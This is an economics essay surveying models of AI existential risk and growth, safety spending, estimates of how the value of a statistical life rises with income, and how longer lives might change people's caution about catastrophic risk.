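If ζ = 1, each discovery carries the same risk whether it comes early or late. Jones's models assume this and include no state risk, so speed makes no difference to risk in them unless society stops altogether. If state risk is added, going faster always lowers total risk. If ζ is above 1, going faster makes each discovery more dangerous, and total risk is lowest at some intermediate speed. When ζ = 2, state risk and transition risk are equal at that speed.

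| Share of today's risk that comes from existing technology | Safest growth rate if growth is now 2% and ζ = 2 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their December 2025 paper, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest growth rate may be finite but remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". As the table shows, knowing that the rate is positive may do little to settle how fast growth should be. Trammell's guess of 80% supports doubling the growth rate, but someone who thinks that nearly all the danger comes from building new AI systems should want a rate that is positive but close to zero.

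Safety policy can make speed less dangerous, because faster change leads the planner to spend more on protection. In the 2024 model, a brief acceleration after the peak lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + b/(γ − 1). That threshold is 5 in the simulated case and 3 with γ = 2. Before the peak, when the planner isn't giving up consumption for safety, ζ must be below 1. The simulation places the present before the peak, so the stricter condition applies today. The looser condition, for after the peak, also assumes that a single safety measure can cover many experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that this is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy separately.

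The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection to the 2020 version. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, while Aschenbrenner's model ties them to consumption. One answer, in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, is that knowledge does no direct damage until somebody uses it, so a civilization could know how to build advanced AI and never do so. This is a fair defence of the model, but it assumes that a civilization would hold back, which is in doubt.

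Aschenbrenner's curves also extend over centuries, while many people expect the decisive AI systems within decades. Alex HT, who defended the model in the same discussion as riceissa, conceded that if such AI comes in the next 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of faster growth may never arrive.

### When safety does not follow from wealth

Faster growth can also be fatal if safety improves with time instead of with income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies cut the risk by a factor of (1 + t)² after t years, however rich society is. Suppose the yearly risk would otherwise be 1% multiplied by the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving forever is 98%. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, that chance is zero because the yearly risk falls too slowly.

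Treaties, inspection systems and a scientific understanding of AI may take years to develop, however rich a society is. If so, a society that grows faster will have had less time to become safer by the time it reaches a given level of income.

The argument for speed also assumes that all technologies accelerate together, so it doesn't support a company that speeds up AI while safety research continues at its old pace. In the 2019 forum discussion, riceissa cited two arguments that slower growth would help with AI in particular. Wei Dai argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and currently receives less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. Alex HT replied that the model doesn't cover such details, and that the effort people put into safety matters more than the years available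 for it.

A temporary boom is worse for safety than a lasting gain. Holness-Tofts and a co-author point out that if the economy speeds ahead and then falls back to its old path, people face the extra danger without becoming permanently richer, so total risk rises. An AI investment bubble could have this effect.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They explicitly say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the model supports. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! about the 2024 version of the paper, ends with the warning that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

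### Rivals

All these results assume a planner who chooses for the whole world. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI and catastrophic risk, objected in the comments on *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* that this assumes away "approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, yet countries own thousands. Governments build dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered, and Shulman argues that this fear can persist however rich they become.

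Trammell agreed that many uncoordinated actors make the world underinvest in safety, but thought neglect of future generations matters more. If the United States cared as much about foreigners as about its own citizens, it might be willing to pay about ten times as much to reduce existential risk. If it cared about its own distant future as much as its present, the increase could be many powers of ten.

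Shulman answered that caring about the distant future also raises the stakes of a conflict. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists favoured a preemptive war because they feared permanent totalitarianism. Trammell accepted this point about arms races, but thought they were less likely to cause a catastrophe than ordinary, profit-driven carelessness in AI and biotechnology. He added that it would be easy to change his mind. Shulman doubted that such carelessness could persist under a rational world government, which would surely delay a technology with a 1% chance of destroying society.

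Their exchange covers two problems with different effects. One is free riding, in which each country leaves others to pay for safety. Suppose the simulated world is split into ten equal countries that each set their own policy. Each country then gets only a tenth of the benefit of its sacrifices, so it makes none until b·λ·V reaches 10. By a rough calculation, the sacrifices start about 80 years later than under a single planner. The yearly risk peaks at 0.9%, and the chance of long-run survival falls from 65% to about 11%. Faster growth still helps, because each country does more for safety as it gets richer.

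The argument is harder to apply to races between rivals. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them, but avoiding defeat by a rival remains at least as important. If they value their lives more, they may even pay more for weapons or AI systems they think will protect them. Growth could then increase spending on both dangerous technology and safety, with no reason to expect overall risk to fall.

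Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology reduces total risk only if policy fails badly and for a long time. They also cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments already do far less about existential risk than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Whether slowing AI would reduce total risk therefore depends on how governments and companies behave, and the model assumes they behave well.

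### Paying for safety instead of slowing down

A society can also spend money directly on making AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much its safety is worth to people who care only about themselves. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

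How much of this a society should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η·δ·V,

where δ is the one-time risk, V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a cautious η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and V = 180, the right side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP.

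Jones is more optimistic about safety work in the main example, where half of the 1% risk is avoidable and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. With five years to prepare, society should spend 16.9% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.78%. With ten years it should spend 15.8%, which lowers the risk to 0.67%, and with 20 years it could spend 10.2% and lower the risk to 0.62%. Extra time makes people safer here because the danger comes all at once at the end, so they can use the earlier years to prepare.

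Jones also runs 10 million simulations in which the risk varies between 0% and 2% and the other main assumptions vary widely. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1% and is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It is zero in a third of them, usually because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are weak evidence of how likely large spending is to be justified in reality. For comparison, Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

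As the value of life rises, it becomes worth paying to reduce smaller risks. The next table applies Jones's main example, with γ = 2, to a society whose income has doubled. The figures for the richer society are new calculations, which assume that a dollar buys as much safety as it does today.

| One-time risk without safety spending | Best share of GDP at today's income | Best share when income has doubled |
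|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 14% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 18% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 22.5% |

A 0.1% risk doesn't justify any spending today, but would justify spending 4% of GDP in the richer society. At a 2% risk, the share hardly changes, because spending has already removed nearly all of the risk that money can remove.

Extra wealth helps with safety only if it arrives before the danger. If AI itself makes society rich, and most of its risk comes at launch, people have to pay for its safety out of their lower, pre-AI incomes. They also have to get the companies building it to take part. Jones considers the outcome without government intervention almost certainly inefficient, because AI companies impose risks on everyone else. Jones also raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

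## Does the value of life rise faster than income?

In Jones's model, a richer society should spend more on AI safety because v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, is assumed to rise with income. The same assumption leads a rich society to refuse a second gamble on AI, and it makes risk eventually fall in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Economists can test this assumption by measuring the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, VSL rises in proportion to income and v stays the same. If it is above 1, v rises. If it is below 1, v falls, and as people get richer they become more willing to risk their lives for a given percentage gain in consumption.

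The elasticity depends on γ. In money, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by about 1/v percent and u′(c) falls by about γ percent, so

income elasticity of VSL = γ + 1/v.

The next table uses this formula with v = 6 today. The last column gives the acceptable-risk cutoff for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% without lengthening anyone's life, with Jones's other values unchanged.

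| Income elasticity of VSL today | Implied γ | v when consumption doubles | Cutoff for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.38 | 4.5 | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 6 | 80% |
| 1.17 | 1 (log) | 6.7 | 36% |
| 1.6 | 1.43 | 8.9 | 12% |
| 2.17 | 2 | 13 | 4.9% |

The top row is absurd as advice. It arises because the model lets growth continue at 10% forever, and when γ is below 0.8, the benefits grow faster than the planner discounts them. But the elasticity also matters a lot in the rest of the column, where a society with γ = 1 should accept a risk 16 times as high as one with γ = 2. The argument for accepting risk in return for longer lives is much less sensitive to the elasticity.

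### Following one country over time

Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, calculated VSLs from the extra pay that American men aged 18 to 45 received for dangerous work. They used five ten-yearly censuses and the rate of fatal accidents in each industry. Work became much safer over those forty years, but the extra pay for a given risk went up. VSL rose from about $1 million to $4–5 million in 1990 dollars. Its elasticity with respect to national income per person was 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the form of the wage equation.

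Each of these figures comes from fitting a line to five points. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.9 to 2.1 for the lower figure and 1.3 to 2.1 for the higher one. When Costa and Kahn use the men's hourly wages instead of national income, the estimates are similar but the intervals run from about zero to 3. They think the true rise in VSL was probably larger than they measured, partly because benefits, which the wage data exclude, became a larger share of workers' pay.

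Costa and Kahn also used their elasticity to predict a VSL of $8.5 million to $12.1 million for 2000, in 2002 dollars. The Department of Transportation's $13.2 million for 2023 is only about $7.8 million in those dollars, which is still below the range predicted for 2000. Their 1980 estimate is $5.5 million to $6.9 million in the same dollars, and American income per person has roughly doubled since then. Taken at face value, these figures would put the elasticity since 1980 well below 1. But the department doesn't use their method or their sample of younger men, and Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, doubts that such a comparison is very informative, because different ways of estimating VSL give such different answers.

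*Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) uses data on more than 10,000 workers a year in Taiwan from 1982 to 1997. VSL rose fivefold in that time, while household earnings rose by 60% and the risk of dying at work fell by almost half. Comparing VSL directly with household earnings gives an elasticity of 4.0 to 4.8, or 2.0 to 3.7 after adjusting for the fall in risk. Hall and Jones took the phrase "survival is a luxury good" from a 2000 manuscript by the same three economists, which covered the same years. Costa and Kahn report that manuscript's elasticity as 1.5 to 2.5.

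Hammitt and colleagues think these figures are biased because a worker's observed VSL depends on the job they have chosen. People who worry less about safety tend to take riskier jobs, and workers make different choices as wages rise and jobs become safer. To allow for this, the researchers first predict each worker's job risk from characteristics such as age, education and household income. They then calculate the VSL that the year's wages imply for that worker and compare it with the worker's household income. The elasticity drops to between 0.75 and 0.91, or to between 0.65 and 0.73 with a simpler regression.

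The correction is reasonable, but it leaves most of the rise in VSL unexplained. With an elasticity of 0.9, a 60% rise in income would raise VSL by about 53%, but VSL rose by about 400%. Taiwan's workers also became older and better educated over the period, and the method assumes that their preferences didn't change. If economic development makes people value safety more through schooling or changing attitudes, a growing society could become much more cautious even though income alone has a modest effect. It would then be unclear whether AI-driven growth would do the same.

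The evidence from two pairs of repeated surveys is mixed. In 2005 and 2016, people in Chengdu, China, answered similar questions about paying for safety, and their answers imply an elasticity of 3. Two identical surveys in the Czech Republic, five years apart, imply an elasticity of 0.77.

### Comparing people and countries

Most of the evidence comes from comparing many studies. *The value of a statistical life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and found an income elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. With later data, *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimated 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and just above 1 for other countries. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) analyzed surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety. It found an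 average elasticity of 0.94 to 1.05, which fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 after controlling for differences between the studies.

The largest recent analysis, *Potential VSL adjustment factors* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), combines 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries, with data from 1970 to 2023. Most versions of the analysis give an elasticity between 1.0 and 1.1. The version closest to Jones's question compares each country only with itself at different dates. It gives an elasticity of about 1.6, but the confidence interval, from −1.5 to 4.8, is too wide to rule out much.

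In the same analysis, studies from 2009 to 2023 report VSLs that are roughly $150,000 lower for each year that their data are more recent, after holding GDP per person and the method constant. This may not be a real decline, because the mix of countries and study designs also changes from year to year, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if VSL were rising faster than income.

OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to assume an elasticity of 1, both across countries and over time. A government that expects real GDP per person to grow by 2% a year would therefore raise its VSL by 2% a year. The OECD also advises testing how much the results depend on this assumption, and suggests trying 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. So for the countries most likely to build advanced AI, official guidance implies that v stays constant in the main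 case and falls in the alternative.

The formula γ + 1/v offers one reason elasticities might be higher in poor countries. When people are poor, v is low, so 1/v is large. With γ = 2, the elasticity is 3.3 at a quarter of today's American consumption, 2.2 at today's level and 2.0 at ten times that level. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, give the similar reason that people close to subsistence can't pay for safety without giving up necessities. The observed pattern therefore fits the model, but most cross-country estimates are too low to be consistent with γ = 2.

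### Why the methods disagree

A single wage study can't easily measure the elasticity, because wages are both the outcome it studies and most of a worker's income. Researchers therefore compare averages from different studies, but these comparisons may reveal little about how a person's choices would change with income. Surveys avoid this problem by comparing richer and poorer people who answered the same questions. Their estimates are usually below 1, and often below 0.5. But one year's income is a poor measure of how rich someone is over a lifetime, so using it makes the elasticity look lower than it is.

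Studies over time have a different weakness, because many other things change along with income. Hammitt and colleagues point out that dangerous old industries may have to pay more because workers see better careers in new ones, which would make the elasticity look too high. But workers in a newly industrial country may not realize that they can use higher incomes to get safer jobs, which would make the elasticity look too low. Trammell adds that people may have learned more about the dangers of jobs such as coal mining, or become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are.

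Studies over time are the most relevant here because the AI question is about one society getting richer. Few exist, and the only one that corrects for workers' job choices gives an elasticity below 1. Elasticities from about 0.5 to 2 are still plausible, and official practice is near the middle of that range. Jones's main example, with γ = 2, implies an elasticity slightly above 2.

### Health spending and medical research

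Jones also looks for signs that societies are already shifting towards saving lives. Health research rose from about 7% of American research and development spending in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. Across eight rich countries, the share rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs went from around 4% of new US patents in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. Health spending also rose as a share of GDP between 1971 and 2010 in all 16 OECD countries that reported data for both years.

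In the two-sector model, people keep moving into life-saving work only if γ is above 1 + β, where β measures how strongly life-saving goods reduce mortality. Jones roughly estimates β at 0.29 by dividing the yearly fall in US mortality from 1960 to 2007 (1.2%) by the yearly growth in real health spending (4.1%). This is probably too high, because it assumes health spending caused the whole decline in mortality. Hall and Jones allow for other causes and find 0.10 to 0.25 for people aged 20 to 80. Consumption growth should therefore slow in the long run if γ is above about 1.1 to 1.3. With v = 6 today, that means an income elasticity of VSL of at least 1.3 to 1.5. Costa and Kahn's estimates meet this condition, but the OECD's recommended value does not.

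The health share could also rise for reasons unrelated to the value of life, such as the rising cost of services. If factories become more productive and nursing doesn't, hospitals must still raise wages to keep their staff, so care becomes more expensive relative to other goods. Official price data seem to support this explanation, since they imply that productivity in American health care has fallen, but they mostly miss improvements in quality. Jones cites a study of heart attacks which found that, after adjusting for better results, the real price of treatment fell by 1.1% a year between 1983 and 1994. Rising costs may explain part of the growth in spending, but probably less than the official prices suggest.

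Insurance may also have raised the health share. Patients who pay only a small part of the bill have little reason to refuse expensive care, which gives drug companies more reason to develop it. Research would then shift toward areas with more spending, as Jones acknowledges. Insurance systems differ widely between countries, so changes specific to American insurance can't explain why the health share rose in all 16 countries. A general expansion of coverage might explain it, but the model doesn't include insurance.

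Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tried to isolate the effect of income by studying counties in the southern United States, where changes in oil prices raised or lowered local incomes. Hospital spending rose by only 0.7% for each 1% rise in income, so its share of income fell as incomes rose. Jones replies that people may save much of a temporary gain, and that a local change in income might not alter the limited choice of health insurance. These are good reasons not to treat 0.7 as the long-run figure, but the study is still the most direct test of the income effect among the evidence Jones considers, and it suggests that the value of life does not rise faster than income.

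The share of American GDP spent on health has also grown more slowly since Jones's data end. According to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, it was a little over 17% in 2010 and, after a jump during the pandemic, was still below 18% in 2023. In Hall and Jones's basic model with γ = 2, a rise in consumption of just one-fifth should have raised the share from 17% to about 20%. Medicine may have become less effective at the margin, or insurers may have controlled prices better. But if such factors can hold the share down for more than a decade, similar ones may have pushed it up before then.

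Health spending is an imperfect measure of safety. It includes cosmetic surgery and knee replacements but leaves out safer roads and fences around swimming pools. It also measures how much people buy, whereas VSL measures what they would pay for one more small cut in risk. Even if v stayed at 6, people could spend a growing share of income on health because medicine offered more treatments worth buying.

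### One number with three jobs

In these models, γ determines how strongly people dislike financial risk, how reluctant they are to move consumption from one year to another, and how fast VSL rises with income. Estimates of γ from these three kinds of evidence don't agree. Jones notes that studies of investment and labour supply commonly put γ above 1.5. Many studies of how people spread consumption over time imply a γ above 1.3, but a few suggest that it is below 1. Comparisons of VSL across countries imply a γ of about 0.4 to 0.9.

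Kaplow pointed out this conflict in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*. In the standard model, the elasticity of VSL can't be lower than γ, so if investors' caution implies a γ of 3, their VSL should rise at least three times as fast as their income. Elasticity estimates of 0.5 or 0.6 are hard to reconcile even with a γ slightly below 1. Hammitt and colleagues note that the link can weaken if people can change their working hours. A more radical way to resolve the conflict is to stop using one number for all three purposes.

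Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, do this with a type of utility function that separates attitudes to risk from willingness to shift consumption over time. In a simple version, lifetime utility W is proportional to consumption, and death has a utility of zero. A second parameter, a, between 0 and 1, measures aversion to the risk of death. A person accepts a one-time risk δ in return for a better life if

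(1 − δ)·W₁^(1−a) > W₀^(1−a),

so the cutoff is δ* = 1 − (W₀/W₁)^(1−a). If a = 5/6, a person wants about 6% more lifelong consumption to accept a 1% risk, just as with v = 6 in Jones's model.

Suppose an AI would permanently double consumption, which would otherwise stay constant. In this version the cutoff is 10.9%, however rich people already are. With Jones's utility function and γ = 2, it is 7.7% today and falls to 0.7% once consumption has risen tenfold. The new formula doesn't depend on people's willingness to shift consumption over time, so they could be as reluctant to shift it as γ = 2 implies without becoming more cautious about extinction as they get richer.

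This approach can also avoid a problem with the standard model, which puts a negative value on the lives of very poor people. *Beyond expected utility in the economics of health and longevity* (Cordoba and Ripoll, 2013) notes that the standard model can also value a poor person's life at less than the income that person would have earned. But *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life* (2024) finds that making utility scale with consumption in this way is very restrictive, because it requires people to be quite willing to shift consumption over time. If they are reluctant, the simple version implies that someone certain to die next year has a lifetime utility of zero, however well they live this year.

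Once we separate the parameters, we can't use studies of saving and investment to determine whether v rises, though it still might. Those studies are the main support for a γ well above 1. Without them, the case for growing caution depends mostly on the few studies that track VSL over time.

### Incomes that nobody has had

Taiwan's GDP per person rose 2.7-fold during the years that Hammitt and colleagues studied, and American income rose roughly 2.5-fold between 1940 and 1980. An AI that raised growth to 10% would multiply consumption by ten in about 23 years. Comparisons between countries cover a much wider range of incomes, but the range ends at the income of today's richest countries, where an AI boom would begin. The OECD warns that its estimates are especially uncertain for very rich or very poor countries.

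Small differences in the elasticity produce large differences in v when we project this far. If v is 6 today and consumption rises tenfold, v falls to 1.9 with a constant elasticity of 0.5, stays at 6 with an elasticity of 1, and rises to 19 with 1.5 or 60 with 2. In Jones's example of an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop using it when v reaches 10. That happens after about ten years with an elasticity of 1.5, and never with an elasticity of 1 or less.

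New products make such projections even harder. Jones's utility function never changes, so its ceiling stays fixed when γ is above 1. Trammell objects that this describes only what people can get from more of the same goods. A person with unlimited quantities of everything sold in London in 1500 would probably be worse off than someone with a large enough amount of what is sold there now. New products can raise the ceiling, and the benefit of an extra dollar can then fall less as people get richer.

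Trammell tests this idea by combining Costa and Kahn's VSL estimates with interest rates, which show how quickly people expect extra money to become less valuable to them. This method implies that the utility of being alive more than tripled for young American men between 1950 and 1980, while an ordinary calculation from consumption, using log utility, gives a rise of only 29%. Trammell doesn't think new products explain the whole gap, since VSL may have grown more slowly than Costa and Kahn estimate, or people may have become more afraid of dying.

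If new products do matter, growth could make people either more or less cautious. Suppose AI leads to products that make a year of life 50% better. If an extra dollar is worth as much as before, v rises from 6 to 9 at the same level of consumption. If the products also make an extra dollar twice as valuable, v instead falls from 6 to 4.5. Trammell, whose work with Aschenbrenner assumes that richer people will want more safety, concludes that they usually have in the past but that this isn't inevitable.

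## Do longer lives make people value safety more?

AI could change how much life people have left to protect as well as how rich they are. If consumption is the same in every future year, a person's remaining life is worth

v/(r + m)

years of consumption, where r is the discount rate and m is the mortality rate. With v = 6 and a discount rate of 1%, that comes to 300 years' consumption for people who expect to live 100 years and 400 for those who expect 200, so the second group would pay a third more for the same small cut in their risk of death.

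| Life expectancy | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 120 | 100 | 75 |
| 40 years | 240 | 171 | 109 |
| 100 years | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| 200 years | 1,200 | 400 | 171 |
| 1,400 years | 8,400 | 560 | 195 |

At a discount rate of 3%, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years adds only 14% to the value of remaining life, and even an endless life is worth no more than 200 years' consumption. In general, a 1% rise in life expectancy raises the value of remaining life by m/(r + m) percent, where r is the discount rate and m is the annual risk of death. With a 1% discount rate, that is 0.71% for someone who expects to live 40 more years and 0.33% for someone who expects to live 200 more. The effect is strongest for people who expect to die soon, so extrapolating from studies of them will overstate how much more careful a society would be if its people lived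 to 200.

Doubling consumption can raise v by more or less than doubling life expectancy does, depending on γ. If γ = 2, it more than doubles v, but with log utility it raises v by only 12%.

The figure of 400 also depends on people continuing to earn in the added years. If someone instead has a fixed sum to live on and earns 1% interest, doubling their life expectancy forces them to cut yearly consumption by a quarter. With γ = 2, v falls from 6 to 4.25, and their remaining life is worth about 212 years of their old consumption, down from 300. Although they have more to lose than before, they can afford to pay less to protect it.

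### Survival gains that reinforce one another

Avoiding a cancer that would kill you at 80 does you little good if a heart attack is certain to kill you at 60. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue that removing one danger therefore gives people more reason to guard against the rest, and that evaluations of health programmes miss this effect. An earlier working-paper version, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions* (1995), looks for the effect in data on a World Health Organization programme that vaccinates against tetanus in newborns. *Applying the competing-risks model to multi-cause mortality* studies the same programme and finds spillovers between medically unrelated causes of death, apparently because families changed their behaviour.

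Murphy and Topel estimate how much past gains in longevity raise the value of further gains in the United States, where life expectancy at birth rose by about seven years for men and five for women between 1970 and 2000. They value a 10% cut in all death rates at $18.5 trillion and attribute 18% of that to the earlier gains. The 18% reflects both higher willingness to pay and the larger number of people alive to benefit.

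The share varies by cause of death. It is 24% for pneumonia and influenza, but 8% for car accidents and 7% for homicide. Pneumonia mostly kills old people, and the earlier gains kept more of them alive and gave them longer to live. Car crashes kill many young people, for whom the extra years are decades away and count for little today. An AI catastrophe would kill people of every age, so its share would presumably fall in between. These figures come from a model of what people should be willing to pay, so they don't show that Americans became more careful.

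### The dead-anyway effect

People in great danger may pay more for safety even if they have little time left. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. Someone who will probably die has little use for money, so they lose little by spending it. If money has no value after death, a person whose risk of death is p will pay 1/(1 − p) times as much for a small cut in risk as someone who is otherwise safe, or twice as much when p is 50%.

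In Pratt and Zeckhauser's main example, someone with wealth of 50 would pay 15.7 to lower their risk of death from 25% to 18.75%. With the same utility function, someone who starts at 6.25% would pay 13.7 for a cut of the same size, and someone who starts at 75% would pay 25.5. So a person forced to play Russian roulette should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove a single bullet, although most people feel the opposite.

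Large payments have the opposite effect, because the more a person has already paid, the harder it is to give up another dollar. A town near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, but few individuals would pay that much to eliminate a 10% risk of their own death.

A cure for ageing lowers the chance of dying this year, so the dead-anyway effect should make long-lived people pay less for safety, but only slightly at ordinary death rates. Halving annual mortality from 1% to 0.5% lowers the multiplier on willingness to pay from 1.010 to 1.005.

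Longer lives can raise what people would pay for AI safety only by adding later years, which is why the discount rate matters so much. Suppose someone faces an AI risk δ and, in the same year, a separate risk m of dying from disease. Cutting δ by a small amount ε raises their chance of survival by ε(1 − m), because AI safety does not help someone the disease kills. But money saved for next year is useful only if they survive both dangers, which has probability (1 − δ)(1 − m). When we divide the gain by the cost, (1 − m) cancels. Curing the disease for that one year would therefore not change what the person would pay for AI safety.

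Pratt and Zeckhauser think governments should correct for the dead-anyway effect when a few people are in danger, because most of the taxpayers who fund the protection will survive and have less money. Extinction would leave no surviving taxpayers. If an AI launch killed everyone, any money saved for later would be worthless, so a government that expects a 50% chance of extinction has good reason to spend more of those savings on safety.

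*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no annuities or life insurance, which let people trade money they would leave at death for money they can use while alive. This criticism is fair for ordinary risks, but nobody could pay out or collect on a policy against human extinction.

### When a life is long enough

If each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, doubling a person's remaining years less than doubles what they stand to lose by dying. With the curvature of 0.26 that Bostrom takes from health economics, doubling those years raises their total value by 67% before any discounting.

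A more extreme view is that people gain little from living past about seventy. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, since there is no use in pouring more water into a full cup. It differs from the idea in medical ethics that everyone deserves a normal lifespan, or "fair innings". If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to 500 too, but on the full cup view they would still gain little from living past about seventy.

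On the full-cup view, centuries of extra life are worth little, so AI has less to offer. Young people also have much more to lose from an early launch than old people, who have already had their share of life. Bostrom concludes that the view would justify waiting significantly longer before launching superintelligence.

But on the same view, people who already live for centuries would be less careful. In a stable population with no ageing and a life expectancy of 1,400 years, about 95% of people would be over seventy. If they had already had nearly all the good that life could give them, they would lose little by dying, and only the youngest 5% would have a strong personal reason to fear extinction.

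Bostrom attributes the view's appeal to the illness and loneliness of old age, not to age itself. The study of hospital patients over eighty supports him in two further ways. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less time for better health than they would have before. Bostrom's answer works well against the claim that life after seventy is bound to be poor, but it doesn't show whether someone's thousandth year would be as good as their fiftieth.

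### Would people who do not age stop taking risks?

We can test whether people who could live for a thousand years would be afraid to leave the house by looking at a one-in-a-million risk of death, roughly the risk of driving for a few hours. The next table shows how much someone who consumes $40,000 a year would pay to avoid that risk, with v = 6.

| Life expectancy | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
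|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | $24 | $12 | $6 |
| 1,400 years | $336 | $22 | $8 |

Someone who would drive to see a friend despite a $12 risk would usually still go if the risk cost them $22, but might well stay home if it cost them $336. Extreme caution therefore makes sense only for people who care about distant centuries nearly as much as about next year.

For those people, caution could also lead to more caution. Without ageing, most deaths would come from accidents, violence and suicide, and careful habits can prevent some of them. If people halved these deaths and their life expectancy rose to 2,800 years, their remaining lives would be worth twice as much without discounting, so each further precaution would be more worthwhile. At a discount rate of 1%, their remaining lives would be worth only about 3% more, and this cycle would soon stop.

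A very cautious society need not refuse AI forever. Bostrom finds that launching superintelligence could eventually be worthwhile even if nobody died from other causes, as long as it would make life much better, people discount the future to some extent, and AI safety keeps improving.

### How people with less time behave

HIV is a natural test of whether people with longer to live take more care, because it kills about ten years after infection. Oster (2012), in *HIV and sexual behavior change*, compares a man who would otherwise live another 11 years with one who would live another 50. Infection would shorten the first man's life by one year and the second's by 40, so the second has much more reason to avoid it.

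Oster uses household surveys from 14 African countries, conducted between 2001 and 2007. Comparing areas directly is misleading because risky sex spreads HIV, so areas with more HIV tend to have more risky sex. Oster therefore uses each area's distance from the centre of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, near where the human epidemic probably began, to isolate differences in HIV rates that come from when the virus arrived. Distance had no clear relationship with education, wealth, or how many older people had had sex before marriage, which makes it less likely that distant areas were different to begin with.

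Among married people, a doubling of HIV prevalence reduced the chance of having several partners by 20%, and of having several partners without using condoms by 30%. Unmarried people showed no significant change. The response was stronger where people faced fewer other dangers, which Oster measured in three ways:

- In areas where fewer children died between the ages of two and five, adults responded more to HIV. Child deaths serve here as a rough measure of adult life expectancy.
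- Risky behaviour fell considerably where there was no malaria, but rose in areas with a lot of it.
- Young women responded less than older women where childbirth was especially dangerous, after allowing for the difference between younger and older men.

The malaria result looks too strong to be an effect of life expectancy alone. By Oster's figures, malaria causes only about 3% of adult deaths from causes other than HIV, so malarial areas probably differ in other ways that affect behaviour. Childbirth is better evidence, because it causes about 30% of such deaths among women of childbearing age, and comparing women with men controls for many local differences. In an earlier working paper also titled *HIV and Sexual Behavior Change*, Oster finds that richer people also respond more. A rough calculation in that paper suggests that differences in income and life expectancy could explain much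 of the gap between Africans' responses and those of gay men in the United States.

The findings are good evidence that people take less care when they expect to die soon anyway, but we can learn much less from them about very long lives. With a 3% discount rate, Oster's second man loses about 24 times as much from HIV as the first. Someone who would otherwise live 200 more years loses only 7% more than someone who would live 100. An AI catastrophe would also kill people immediately instead of after ten years, so losses would differ less even among people with short lives.

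Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age and is eventually fatal, gives a cleaner comparison. The child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting it. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compares people who started with the same risk, some of whom turned out to carry the mutation. Carriers completed less education and job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy went with roughly 10% lower college attendance, an elasticity of about 1.

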